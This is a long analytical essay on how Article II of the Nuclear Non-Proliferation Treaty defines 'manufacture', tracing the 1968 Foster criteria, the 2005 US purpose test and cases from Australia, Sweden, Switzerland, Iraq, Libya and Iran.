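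The Belgian delegate had heard of the aide-memoire by 14 May, the day after Fisher delivered it. De Palma, an American official, soon told the Australians he believed that America's NATO allies had already received copies, with one paragraph deleted (recorded in a later *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs*). Italy certainly knew its contents. On 11 July, the day after Foster testified, the Italian ambassador in Canberra asked Australia to support an approach to Washington, because Italy wanted the State Department to keep certain points of the aide-memoire from Congress (Booker, 1968, *Record by Booker of Meeting with Majoli*). Booker, the Australian official who received him, replied that Australia attached considerable importance to Congress receiving the document. A private assurance from one ally would have been much less useful to Australia than a statement in the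 public record.

Josef Goldblat, a historian of arms control, wrote that nobody has challenged the Foster criteria, according to Acton's post on Arms Control Wonk. The absence of objections is the best argument for giving the criteria weight, because Foster's statement entered the record within days of the treaty's opening for signature, and states that ratified afterwards had a chance to object. Weiss adds that George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated for the United States and the Soviet Union, found that historians of the negotiations generally treat the criteria as authoritative. Timerbaev would have had every reason to say so if the Americans had invented them.

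But the silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the governments that might have started a debate deliberately avoided one. The American embassy told Australia in early May that discussing "manufacture" in the General Assembly would be unhelpful and might damage Australia's interests. Britain was more candid. Another *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs* (1968) reports that the British disarmament ambassador, I. F. Porter, said his government did not want the Assembly to discuss how far non-nuclear countries could go towards a nuclear capability without breaking the treaty. He feared that too much discussion could produce a definition "tighter than their own view". He thought the Americans and the Soviets agreed with the British about what research the treaty allowed.

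Porter's remark is also the clearest evidence that an ally of the United States wanted to leave "manufacture" undefined for reasons other than drafting difficulty. Britain expected an open debate to lead to tighter restrictions on states than the existing text imposed. The other parties' silence is therefore not evidence that they supported the American view, since nobody asked them and some might have wanted a stricter rule.

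Japan may also be an exception to "unchallenged". Its 1975 paper put the limit at the actual production of explosive devices. If Japan meant finished devices, its position contradicts Foster on components. If it counted making a component as a stage of production, the two positions are compatible and Japan was only defending research. Weiss himself thinks it unclear whether all the parties would agree with the criteria, and Jonas (2014), a lawyer, still devoted an article to the meaning of the word, *Ambiguity Defines the NPT*.

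Acton overstates the record when he writes that the negotiators eventually agreed on the criteria. The Americans wrote them for one worried ally, passed them to others and then published them. An international court could use Foster's statement as supplementary evidence of what "manufacture" meant in 1968. It would probably find the rule on prototypes and single-use components persuasive, because that rule fits the treaty's words and purpose. It would have less reason to follow what Foster said about the purpose of an activity, because his wording there was tentative.

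The statement constrains the United States most, because it told its allies and the Senate that safeguarded enrichment for a peaceful programme is lawful. It therefore cannot easily accuse another state of manufacturing a bomb merely because that state enriches uranium, and has to show that the programme is not peaceful. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2021) reprinted Foster's remarks more than fifty years after he made them.

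## Purpose: how intent is inferred and who may decide

On the wide reading of "manufacture", a state violates Article II by enriching uranium for a bomb but not by enriching it for a power station. Somebody then has to establish what the uranium is for, and governments rarely admit to wanting a bomb. Libya's officials handed over documents proving that the country had sought nuclear weapons, but Squassoni (2005), in *NPT Compliance*, suggests that Libya may be an exception. In other cases, anyone applying a purpose test has to infer the purpose from what a state builds, buys and hides. The United States set out a method for this in 2005, but the NPT gives nobody the authority to apply it on behalf of all the parties.

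### The American standard of 2005

The US government reports regularly to Congress on whether other countries keep their arms control agreements. The August 2005 edition, the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005), was the first to specify which article of the NPT a country had violated. The department explained that a state can breach Article III, on safeguards, through simple error, while an Article II violation "necessarily represents a willful subversion" of the treaty's core principles. Some 47 countries were then in breach of Article III because they had not concluded their safeguards agreements by the deadline. Their lateness was little evidence that they wanted a bomb.

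The department saw no "bright-line" rule for Article II. Citing Foster's 1968 statement, it held that an assessment must look at the "totality of the facts" and that judgments about purpose are central to it. It listed five warning signs. The last column of the table adds a possible non-weapons explanation for each.

| Warning sign | The department's examples | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
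| Undeclared nuclear facilities | None given | Fear of sabotage, or of foreign pressure to close the plant |
| Procurement that does not fit a civil programme | Clandestine networks, front companies, false statements about end use | Export controls that prevent open purchases |
| Security beyond what a civil plant needs | None given | Fear of attack or theft |
| A pattern of safeguards violations | Wilful violations, systematic deception of the IAEA | A wish to hide a civilian plant |
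| A programme that makes sense only for weapons | Making heavy water when the country's reactors use only light water; enriching uranium when cheaper energy or foreign fuel is available | Prestige, submarine propulsion, independence from suppliers |

The department treated work to acquire or test the non-nuclear components of a bomb as more direct evidence. It attributed this to Foster, but Foster had mentioned just the production of components that could only have relevance to a nuclear explosive device. The department's 2005 version adds buying and testing and omits the word "only", so it could also cover parts with ordinary uses.

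### Sanders's mock-up

At the 2005 Review Conference, US representative Jackie Sanders argued that Article II covers more than an assembled weapon. Her example was a mock-up of a bomb's non-nuclear shell, built without breaking any safeguards obligation. According to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2005), she said it would be "folly" for the other parties not to act in such a case.

The example is a good argument against the narrow reading but a much weaker one for judging states by their purpose. A working mock-up would almost certainly include components that are useful only in a nuclear explosive device, and making those is manufacture under Foster's statement. Someone who found the mock-up could therefore identify manufacture without having to infer the government's intentions.

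Sanders then listed activities that are far more ambiguous: seeking enrichment or reprocessing plants without a clear economic or peaceful justification, building or buying in secret, leaving safeguards violations uncorrected, and deceiving inspectors. She did not mention excessive security, which is also missing from the text the United States proposed a few days later. American officials may have thought it too weak a sign, since a state that expects an air raid will also guard a civilian plant heavily.

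That text, the United States' *Strengthening the implementation of articles I and II of the Treaty* (2005), would have committed the whole conference to the purpose test. It also went further than Foster, who had referred to the purpose of acquiring a *device*. It urged states to refrain from activities designed to develop a weapons *capability*, and asked the parties to stop violations "well before" they resulted in "actual manufacture". But Article II forbids manufacture, and if a state has not yet manufactured anything, acquired a device or sought help, it is hard to see which part of the article it has violated.

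The American wording would have restored much of the ban on preparation that the Soviet Union proposed in 1965 and later gave up. Spies thinks the Soviet ban would have given the parties more assurance, although "preparation" would have been about as hard to interpret and verify as "manufacture".

The conference ended on 27 May 2005 without a consensus. In her closing statement, reproduced in JURIST's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference closing statement* (2005), Sanders still counted it as progress that this was the first such conference to examine indicators of Article II violations in detail. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2006) shows that Mexico's delegate shared the concern about violations but wanted the parties to judge compliance by the treaty's wording and by commitments they had freely made at earlier conferences. He promised to propose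 "more objective compliance yardsticks". But the treaty's wording gives no standard for deciding what counts as "manufacture".

At the same meeting Sanders reminded the parties that a review conference cannot amend the treaty and that its declarations do not change anyone's legal obligations. She was defending the American record on disarmament, but the point also applied to her own government's proposal. Even if every party had accepted the proposal, it could only have been an agreed interpretation of Article II.

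### From warning signs to a violation

The American argument has four steps:

1. An activity violates Article II if the state undertakes it in order to acquire a nuclear explosive device.
2. Outward facts can reveal that purpose, even when the government denies it.
3. Several warning signs together can make a weapon the best explanation of a nuclear programme.
4. The state wants the device itself, and not merely the ability to make one later.

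The opening step is a legal claim that specialists dispute. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2009 that the State Department relied heavily on states' apparent intentions, and that not all experts accept these as grounds for finding a violation. It cited a dissenter, Andreas Persbo of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre in London, without giving his reasons. One good reason would be that Article II lists acts, and a state can intend an act without having begun it, just as a family that buys land because it wants a house has not started to build one. Foster, too, had treated purpose only as evidence.

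Spies disputes that outward facts reveal the purpose, arguing that a state could do everything on Sanders's list without trying to acquire a bomb. The plants that make reactor fuel can also serve a weapons programme, and a government may want them for prestige or for naval propulsion. A lack of economic justification need not indicate a weapons programme either, since governments often fund defence and welfare programmes that look wasteful to an outside critic but legitimate to their own citizens. These points hold for each sign taken alone, but the State Department did not rely on any one sign, and a state that showed all five would be much harder to excuse.

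How much harder depends on whether the signs are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four signs in the table is three times as likely in a state that wants a bomb as in one that does not. If the signs were independent, finding all four would multiply the odds of a weapons purpose by 81. But the undeclared building, the false paperwork, the guards and the safeguards violations could all result from a single decision to hide a plant. In that case the odds would rise by a factor closer to three, and counting the signs separately would make the case look much stronger than it is.

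The remaining sign, a programme that makes sense only for weapons, does not follow from secrecy, so it adds the most evidence. It is also the only one that requires foreigners to judge another country's energy policy. Jonas and Braunstein report a more careful version from the lawyer Eldon Greenberg, who would presume a weapons purpose only if the proliferation risk is great, no reasonable civilian justification exists and safeguards are not certain to be effective. A presumption at least gives the accused state something definite to rebut. But the safeguards condition excludes very few cases, because inspectors can seldom offer certainty.

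American officials also wanted to shift the burden of proof onto states. An American statement in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* calls for states to be open enough about their activities to demonstrate their peaceful intent. Squassoni notes that it is unclear who would decide that a state had not been transparent enough, or how anyone would measure transparency. A state can open a particular building to visitors but not every building, and it would struggle to prove that it has no hidden purpose.

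The weakest step is probably the inference from wanting the capability to wanting the bomb. When Sanders applied the test to Iran, she inferred an intent to manufacture weapons from a determination to acquire the capability to do so. Yet Spies points out that any state with an advanced fuel industry could have an arsenal within a short time, whatever its intentions. Such a state's leaders may be undecided, or its generals may want a bomb when its ministers do not. If a plant's purpose determines whether it is lawful, a new government with different plans could also change the plant's legal status overnight, without any change that an inspector could see.

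The State Department avoided this problem with safeguards by writing that a country can be found non-compliant even if it lacked intent, since an unintended failure can still be serious. It could not treat Article II the same way because it had made purpose central to its reading of that article.

### What Article II would cover without purpose

Defenders of the American standard can reply that if purpose does not count, Article II covers only finished bombs, and the other parties could not object until it was too late to do much.

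This reply overstates the danger, because Foster's rule on single-use components requires no finding about purpose and applies well before assembly. But the reply is persuasive for an enrichment plant built to supply a bomb, and for parts with other uses that a state orders for one, because the rule covers neither. Producing the fissile material is among the largest tasks in a weapons programme, and a ban that does not cover it until somebody makes a single-use component may come too late.

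The parties still cannot entirely avoid the question of purpose, because Article IV protects nuclear energy only "for peaceful purposes". According to Jonas and Braunstein, the negotiators deliberately left enrichment and reprocessing out of that article so that both classes of state could present the result at home as a victory. The text therefore doesn't determine whether an enrichment plant with no economic justification keeps its protection. Losing that protection would not breach Article II, as the example of submarine fuel shows.

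Evidence of purpose is most reliable when it concerns a particular object, such as an order for dual-use parts that mentions a warhead, and least reliable when it consists only of doubts about a country's energy policy.

### The limits of the IAEA's mandate

The State Department wrote in 2005 that the IAEA does not determine whether states comply with the NPT, and that such questions are for the parties. On that view, it is for the parties to judge a state's purpose, even though the IAEA's inspectors visit its plants.

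The agency's authority is tied to nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, told an interviewer in February 2005 that the agency had no general authority to hunt for "every computer study on weaponization". He said its task was to make sure that states declared all their nuclear material. A year later, in a report that the Congressional Research Service quotes, he told the Board of Governors that the agency's legal authority to investigate possible weapons work was limited "absent some nexus to nuclear material". Sanders's mock-up would have no such nexus, so the agency's authority to investigate it would be limited.

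States that accept an additional protocol must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material. But designing a bomb is not fuel-cycle research. In its September 2026 update, the Congressional Research Service still describes safeguards agreements as a way to detect diverted nuclear material and undeclared nuclear activities. Inspectors have the least authority over weaponization, even though that stage reveals a state's purpose most clearly.

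The Board of Governors can find by a simple majority that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement. Spies thinks the only relevant question is whether the agency can verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The State Department took a broader view, under which failing to declare even a very small quantity of material could count as non-compliance if the state was doing work closely related to weapons. On either view, the Board is judging compliance with the safeguards agreement, and Squassoni stresses that a safeguards violation is not automatically a violation of the NPT.

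### The Security Council and the other parties

The Board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which has far greater powers. Under the UN Charter, the Council may impose sanctions, and all UN members must carry out its decisions. But the Charter authorises the Council to respond to threats to international peace, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the Council nor the General Assembly is responsible for adjudicating treaty violations.

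The Council can therefore order a state to close an enrichment plant that nobody has found unlawful, and can ignore a clear violation of Article II if its members see no threat. It has little need to interpret "manufacture", because it declared in 1992 and again in 2004 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a threat to peace. Its five permanent members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, which Article II does not bind. Because each of them has a veto, an ally of one may escape action that another state would face for the same conduct.

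Other arms control agreements have provided more for resolving disputes. Squassoni gives the example of the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which created a commission for that purpose. The NPT has no standing body. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a review conference could find that a state had violated the treaty. But these conferences meet only every five years and, as Spies notes, have no power to impose sanctions. They also try to reach their conclusions by consensus, so the accused state can block a finding against it by objecting.

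The 2026 Review Conference failed, apparently over references to Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the United States had insisted on including them. Since the conference could not agree to mention the programme, it was unlikely to rule on the programme's purpose.

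Each government is therefore left to judge the others. In 2005 the State Department found that Iran, North Korea, Libya and the former government of Iraq had all failed to comply with Article II. It also suspected Sudan of violating the ban on chemical weapons, but said in the same report that it lacked the evidence to decide. The department said its findings rested partly on classified information, so most other parties could not check them. A state that judges another to be in breach may also penalise it. The department argued that a country in breach of Article II cannot invoke Article IV against measures that other states take against its nuclear programme.

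According to News Times' *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026), Iran's mission to the United Nations made its own judgment in May 2026, accusing the United States of violating Articles I and VI for 56 years, and added that no legal restriction exists on the level of uranium enrichment. The NPT sets no such limit, but under the American standard, which Iran has never accepted, enrichment far above any civilian need would still be evidence of purpose.

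## States that prepared or kept the option open

Before deciding whether to join the NPT, Australia tried to find out how close to a bomb a party could lawfully come. In March 1968 it asked friendly governments seven questions, and their replies are among the frankest statements about "manufacture". Sweden and Switzerland maintained some weapons expertise while the treaty was taking shape, and most of the details about both countries came out years later. Iraq and Libya secretly went much further after they had joined.

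### Australia's seven questions

Australia's Department of External Affairs wanted to sign early, while the Atomic Energy Commission and parts of the defence establishment wanted to keep the option of a bomb. A Defence Department paper of March 1968 concluded that Australia could build nuclear weapons from its own resources if it thought them desirable. External Affairs had suggested that a party in extreme danger could reach an advanced stage of weapons production before announcing its withdrawal. The paper pointed out that if Australia could do this, so could every other party, and the treaty would not be effective.

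Reynolds and Lee (2013), in *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974*, reprint the questions as External Affairs cabled them to its embassies on 15 March. Three of them dealt with manufacture and intent:

- Did the treaty aim to stop research "directed solely towards improving a country's capacity to produce nuclear weapons"? If so, would it freeze existing inequalities and favour the more advanced countries if they later withdrew?
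- Could a party do any work with a genuine peaceful intent, such as enriching uranium for a civilian reactor, even if the work also brought it closer to a bomb?
- Who would establish that intent, and would it be the IAEA?

The other four dealt with the storage of surplus fissile material, military uses such as ship propulsion, later changes to safeguards, and regional groupings like Euratom.

A country interested only in electricity would have needed to ask about peaceful work, but not about research directed solely at weapons. Ronald Hope-Jones, who handled the questions at the British Foreign Office, noticed this and told the Australians that they seemed concerned about how far a country could develop its nuclear potential without breaching the treaty. He added, perhaps out of tact, that governments with this concern were often thinking of what other countries might do. The Australian papers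 show that officials were thinking about what Australia might do as well as what other countries might do.

### The British and Canadian replies

The Foreign Office replied on 17 April that Article II would not forbid research and development "up to the threshold of manufacture", even if the only aim was to improve a country's capacity to make weapons. It did not say where that threshold was. Its reason, which the Americans also gave in May, was that such work overlaps with peaceful research. But it warned that a country caught doing identifiable weapons work would cast doubt on its own good faith, that its rivals would probably start similar work, and that some parties might withdraw from the treaty.

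The legal division of Canada's foreign ministry replied two days later. Bailey (1968), Australia's high commissioner in Ottawa, sent the text to Canberra in *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs*. The Canadian lawyers began with the American principle that the treaty deals only with what it prohibits. A non-nuclear-weapon state could therefore do anything with nuclear explosives short of receiving, manufacturing or otherwise acquiring them. How much research this allowed depended on "how broad an interpretation is given to the word 'manufacture'". A nuclear-weapon state could also help with anything short of manufacture, so a narrow reading would permit more foreign help as well as more work at home.

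The lawyers were more definite that Articles III and IV allowed peaceful research, even if it was also significant for making a bomb. They did not say whether intent was relevant. They wrote that "to the extent that intent may be relevant", each party would decide for itself whether conduct revealed by IAEA inspectors was a violation.

Bailey added that the Canadians regarded the question of where manufacturing begins and ends as essentially one for technicians. But their own technicians had given the lawyers little help, and the lawyers suspected that the technicians would disagree with one another if they had to answer it. Such disagreement would not be surprising, because an engineer can say what a part does and how much work remains, but which step a treaty ought to forbid is a legal and political choice that technical expertise cannot settle.

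### The meeting in Canberra

On the day Canada replied, an American team led by Herbert Scoville of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency met Australian officials in Canberra. The team included the agency's general counsel, George Bunn. Scoville began by saying that the treaty permitted research and development. When an Australian asked if this was true even if the real intention was to improve a weapons capability, he said yes. He also said that research short of assembling a device would "probably" be allowed.

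Scoville's answers became less certain when the Australians asked about particular objects. A scientist from their Atomic Energy Commission asked about making one specialised part of a bomb, and Scoville did not know if that would count as manufacture. M. R. Booker of External Affairs then suggested that making anything that had a peaceful use would be lawful, even if it also had a use in weapons, but that making a part with only a weapons use would presumably be banned. Scoville said this made sense, but he thought it would be a mistake to try to define the term too precisely.

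Another Australian, W. B. Pritchett, objected that Scoville had earlier seemed to allow all work short of manufacture. Bunn replied that a state that made all the parts of a weapon without assembling them would presumably be in breach. So within one meeting the Americans had moved from roughly the narrow reading of "manufacture" to roughly the middle one.

The written American answer of 13 May contained nearly the same rule that Booker had proposed 24 days earlier. The Americans may already have had it in mind, but in the minutes an Australian states it first. Australia had good reason to like the rule, because a ban limited to single-use parts would leave the country free to do almost everything else. The component rule carries a little more weight than if the Americans alone had invented it, because a government that wanted as much freedom as possible found it tolerable.

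Scoville's answer on intent has held up less well. He told the meeting that the IAEA would decide what was allowed. The Canadians left that decision to each party, and the State Department took the same position in 2005.

Booker also asked whether a number of countries could come close to making weapons. Bunn thought they would have little incentive to do so, because they would be promising not to develop weapons at all. But in an American memorandum of 24 April, which the Nautilus Institute quotes, Bunn described the Australian atomic energy officials he was talking to as confident, and said they wanted to be able to make a weapon at very short notice if India and Japan acquired one.

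### What Australia concluded

The Defence Committee, a group of senior officials, told the Cabinet on 26 April that Australia had an interest in developing its potential to make nuclear weapons "to the maximum extent possible without breach of the Treaty". It reported that the Americans would count some preparatory work as part of manufacture but would not define that work, which left "an uncertain 'grey area'". The committee thought that, on the American view as it stood, Australia could lawfully cut the time it needed to produce a weapon to about three years. Officials had estimated in March that, without the treaty, producing one would take seven to ten years from Australia's existing level.

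The March paper had also said that weapons studies with no other likely objective "might be regarded as constituting a breach" of Article II, so some Australian officials had expected a stricter rule than the one Scoville described.

On 17 May Australia told the General Assembly that, as it understood the treaty, no nuclear activity was prohibited and no state could be denied supplies "until it is clearly established" that they would be used to manufacture a nuclear explosive device. This reading puts the whole burden of proof on the accuser, which is nearly the opposite of what American officials later wanted. It also makes it hard to stop a programme early, because evidence that clear usually appears only when a programme is well advanced.

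Pritchett reported in June that other delegations widely shared Australia's views on "manufacture". He had also sounded out the Soviet negotiator, Roshchin, who expressed disappointment with Australia's position but did not comment on any particular point. Pritchett admitted, though, that the delegation had found relatively little interest in the points it wanted to discuss, so some of the agreement he found may have been indifference.

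In a memorandum of July 1968, which Booker attached to his record of meeting the Italian ambassador, Italy objected that the Americans would prohibit the manufacture of elements "which might be utilized in connection with explosive devices". Italy found no basis for such a ban in any article of the treaty and thought it would restrict essential research. But the American rule was narrower than the one Italy described, covering only components with no relevance except to a nuclear explosive device. Booker told the ambassador that Australia read the American note as allowing any manufacturing process with a peaceful purpose, and the ambassador believed his government would fully accept that reading. Italy's protest weakens the claim that nobody has ever challenged the Foster criteria, even if a misunderstanding explains much of it.

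*From Ambivalence to Influence*, a study of Australia's part in the negotiations, credits Australian pressure with persuading the United States to share its interpretations with the Western alliance. This claim is too broad, because NATO governments had received the American answers on weapons transfers and control in 1967. It is much more convincing for the interpretation of "manufacture", since the American note replied to Australia's question.

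Australia still took almost two years to sign. Gorton (1970), in *Signing of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, announced on 18 February that the Cabinet had decided to sign, "but with reservations". According to Corkery's *Submission from Corkery to McMahon*, the foreign ministry took the government's statement on signing to mean that Australia was acting in good faith and would seek understandings on its remaining concerns before ratifying. Australia ratified the treaty on 23 January 1973 (United Nations, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1973), under a new Labor government. It never built a weapon, so no other party had to decide whether its generous reading of the treaty was right.

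### Swedish research on protection

The Swedish government banned research and development of nuclear weapons but allowed its scientists to study how best to defend the country against a nuclear attack. Bergenäs explains that this boundary was hard to keep because knowing how a nuclear detonator works helps in defending against the weapon. For the same reason, he finds it hard to say exactly when Sweden's offensive work ended, although he considers it safe to say that it was over by the time Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

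In a Japanese-language paper, the historian Thomas Jonter also writes that Sweden ended more than twenty years of weapons research by signing the treaty. But the full title of *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* (Jonter 2002) extends the period to 1972, and the experiments of that year are the main reason to be cautious about the earlier date.

In 1985, the Swedish government opened an investigation into reports that the military had secretly continued nuclear weapons research in defiance of Parliament. The defence research authority confirmed that it had set off ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report*. The authority said the experiments had tested the effects of conventional explosives on plutonium, and that the plutonium had not detonated. The defence minister, Anders Thunborg, said that Sweden had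 taken an absolutely firm stand against producing nuclear arms.

Sweden had been bound by the treaty for two years when it carried out these experiments. If the authority's account is right, none of them was a nuclear explosion, and on the narrow reading Sweden had not manufactured a nuclear explosive device. To find a violation on the middle reading, someone would have to show that the apparatus included parts useful only in a bomb. The wide reading depends on why the scientists wanted the results. The authority's explanation does not settle this, because knowing how explosives affect plutonium could help with either designing weapons or studying accidents and protection. No other party seems to have accused Sweden of violating Article II.

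Sweden's nuclear inspectorate later commissioned Jonter to examine the historical record in preparation for the wider IAEA scrutiny that the additional protocol would bring. The inspectorate concluded from his survey of the defence research archives that Swedish weapons research had ended. It said openly that its main objective was to show the IAEA that all such activities had stopped (Jonter). That purpose makes the report less persuasive than a neutral inquiry would be, although Jonter stated that his conclusions were his own. By commissioning the report, Sweden also accepted that a state with this kind of past should be able to account for it, which the Australian formula of 1968 would not have required.

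### A Swiss committee that continued after signature

Switzerland's preparation was mostly on paper. Its defence ministry set up a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues, which first met in September 1969, two months before Switzerland signed the NPT. The committee was supposed to preserve the country's ability to build a weapon if the treaty failed. It continued after Switzerland ratified the treaty in 1977, until the government dissolved it in November 1988. The military historian Jürg Stüssi-Lauterburg described its work in an official account that became public in the mid-1990s.

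The Swiss could argue that the treaty allows withdrawal, and that a prudent government may plan for it. Discussing a bomb, as the committee did, is not manufacturing one in any ordinary sense of the word. The committee's purpose is harder to defend, since the committee, unlike a civilian enrichment plant, existed because of the possibility of a Swiss bomb. But it served only to keep an option open, which Foster's purpose test does not clearly cover.

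Other governments did not know about the committee until the account appeared, and by then the committee no longer existed. Their silence is therefore not evidence of how they read Article II. The case does show that one careful government, which had asked in 1967 for assurances about its civilian industry, was willing to plan for a bomb for eleven years after ratifying the treaty.

### Iraq and Libya

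Iraq was a party to the NPT when it secretly enriched uranium and worked on a weapon design. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, it first told inspectors that its enrichment programme was peaceful. When inspectors seized documents about weapons design that September, Iraq acknowledged that it had studied weaponization but said its leaders had not decided to build a bomb. This was a much less believable version of the argument about keeping the option open. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had started a crash programme in 1990 to make a weapon using fuel from its safeguarded research reactors.

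Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programme. It had bought enrichment equipment from a clandestine supply network, along with documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Libya did not claim that the programme had been peaceful, but it told the IAEA that it had not acted on the weapon documents.

| Who judged | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | Breach of its safeguards agreement, July 1991 | Breach of its safeguards agreement, March 2004 |
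| UN Security Council | Breach of the safeguards agreement and of Iraq's "commitments as a party" to the NPT, August 1991, with no article named | No separate finding of a breach; a statement in April 2004 welcomed Libya's decision to disarm |
| US State Department, 2005 | Breach of Article II | Breach of Article II |

The Security Council came closest to an international ruling in Resolution 707, on Iraq. But it reasoned that Iraq had violated the NPT by breaching its safeguards agreement, which suggests a breach of Article III rather than Article II. It also adopted the resolution a month before inspectors seized the design documents. It did not need to interpret "manufacture", because in April 1991 it had already imposed a separate ban on Iraqi weapons research and components that was much wider than Article II.

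Only the United States found that either country had violated Article II. That finding is easy to justify on the wide reading, since both countries had enrichment programmes meant to supply weapons. The middle reading requires evidence that Iraq had made a prototype or a component usable only in a nuclear explosive device.

Libya is a clearer case because it accepted weapon design documents from abroad. Article II separately bans seeking or receiving assistance in manufacture, and Weiss reports that the drafters took this to cover design information, so Libya's accusers did not have to show that it had manufactured anything. Libya could have argued that unused documents had not assisted any manufacture, but that would not answer the ban on seeking assistance.

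## Iran's weaponization studies and the dispute over Article II

Iran has never admitted that it wanted a bomb, as Libya and eventually Iraq did. But the IAEA has concluded that Iran did a range of work relevant to a nuclear explosive device, mostly before the end of 2003, and that this work got no further than studies and some technical skills. No other case depends so directly on where "manufacture" begins. Governments, inspectors and lawyers have argued about Iran for more than twenty years, and no international body has decided where that point is.

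### What the IAEA concluded in 2011 and 2015

The agency became concerned in 2002 about undisclosed nuclear work by organisations linked to Iran's military. In 2005 it learned of a collection of documents from a member state. Inspectors called it the "alleged studies documentation". It ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. In an annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the agency explained what it made of these papers and of the information it had gathered since. It listed four kinds of activity:

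- attempts, some of them successful, by people and bodies linked to the military to buy nuclear-related and dual-use equipment;
- attempts to develop undeclared ways of producing nuclear material;
- the acquisition of nuclear weapons information from a clandestine supply network; and
- work on an Iranian weapon design, including the testing of components.

Some of this work had both civilian and military uses, but some was specific to nuclear weapons. The agency judged the information "overall, credible". More than ten member states had supplied material that tended to support the documents, and people involved in the work had given inspectors similar accounts. The agency concluded that the work was part of a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of it might still be going on.

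On the day of its nuclear deal with the major powers in July 2015, Iran also agreed to answer the IAEA's remaining questions. The agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) covers twelve areas, including procurement, conventional explosives, computer modelling, preparations for a test and the fitting of a payload to a missile. Its conclusion was narrower than the one the agency had reached four years earlier. The agency judged that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation "suitable for the coordination" of work relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that some activities took place later, but not as part of a coordinated effort.

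The United States Institute of Peace's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reproduces the IAEA's main conclusion that Iran's weaponization-related activities "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain technical competences. The IAEA found no credible indications that these activities continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with them.

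Iran denied nearly all of it. In May 2008 it gave the agency a 117-page reply that called the documents "forged" and their data "fabricated", although it confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations. In 2015 it denied that it had ever had a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive device, and that the AMAD Plan had existed. According to the agency's information, the work was concentrated in that plan, under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in the early 2000s. Iran did confirm a significant proportion of what the agency knew about the organisations involved. In January 2016 it sent a summary of its own assessment, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission*.

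In November 2007, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iranian military bodies had been working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons, and that Iran halted this programme in autumn 2003. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted by mid-2007.

In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented parts of it that April, including what he described as a plan to design, produce and test five warheads. Iran called the archive a fabrication, while the US government called it authentic.

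### Whether Iran did the work, and why

Anyone who accuses Iran of manufacturing a device has to show that Iran did the work, that it wanted a device, and that the work went far enough to count as manufacture. An accusation about foreign help requires less proof, because Article II separately forbids a state from seeking or receiving assistance in manufacturing one.

The evidence that Iran did at least some of the work is strong. Its main weakness is that so many of the documents came from governments that regard Iran as an enemy, and agreement among several intelligence services proves less if they relied on the same original source. But forgery does not easily explain physical traces. In September 2018 Netanyahu publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, and inspectors found particles of undeclared uranium in samples they took there in 2019. According to an archive's summary,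 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) named Turquzabad as one of three sites that had been part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the nuclear material there. The particles show undeclared nuclear work, but do not by themselves show work on a bomb.

The IAEA deliberately described activities as "relevant to" a nuclear explosive device and an organisation as "suitable" for coordinating them, without stating that Iran had decided to build one. The American intelligence agencies did say what the work was for. If the warhead plan in the Israeli archive is authentic, it is the kind of evidence a purpose test needs, because it concerns a particular object. The missile work also suggests a nuclear purpose. Article II does not cover delivery vehicles, so Iran could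 not have violated it merely by redesigning part of a missile to hold a new payload. But the documents linked that redesign to the other studies, and it is hard to see why the same people would have pursued both unless the payload was nuclear.

The evidence for the years after 2003 is more ambiguous. According to information the agency received, Iran stopped the AMAD Plan late that year, fully documented the work, and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. A government has little reason to keep full records of how to make a bomb unless it wants to keep the option of building one, and the American intelligence estimate of 2007 judged that Iran was at a minimum keeping that option open. Foster's purpose test, which refers to acquiring a device, fits Iran's work before the halt much better than its conduct afterward.

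### Components, trial parts and computer models

No published IAEA finding shows that Iran built a prototype, so on the middle reading of "manufacture" the case against Iran depends on components useful only in a nuclear explosive device. In 2011 the agency wrote that Iran had tested components. In 2015 it found that detonators Iran had developed had characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device, but it acknowledged that civilian industry and conventional armed forces increasingly use such detonators. Foster's statement covers components that could have relevance only to a nuclear explosive device. The word "only" excludes these detonators because they have other uses, whatever Iran wanted them for.

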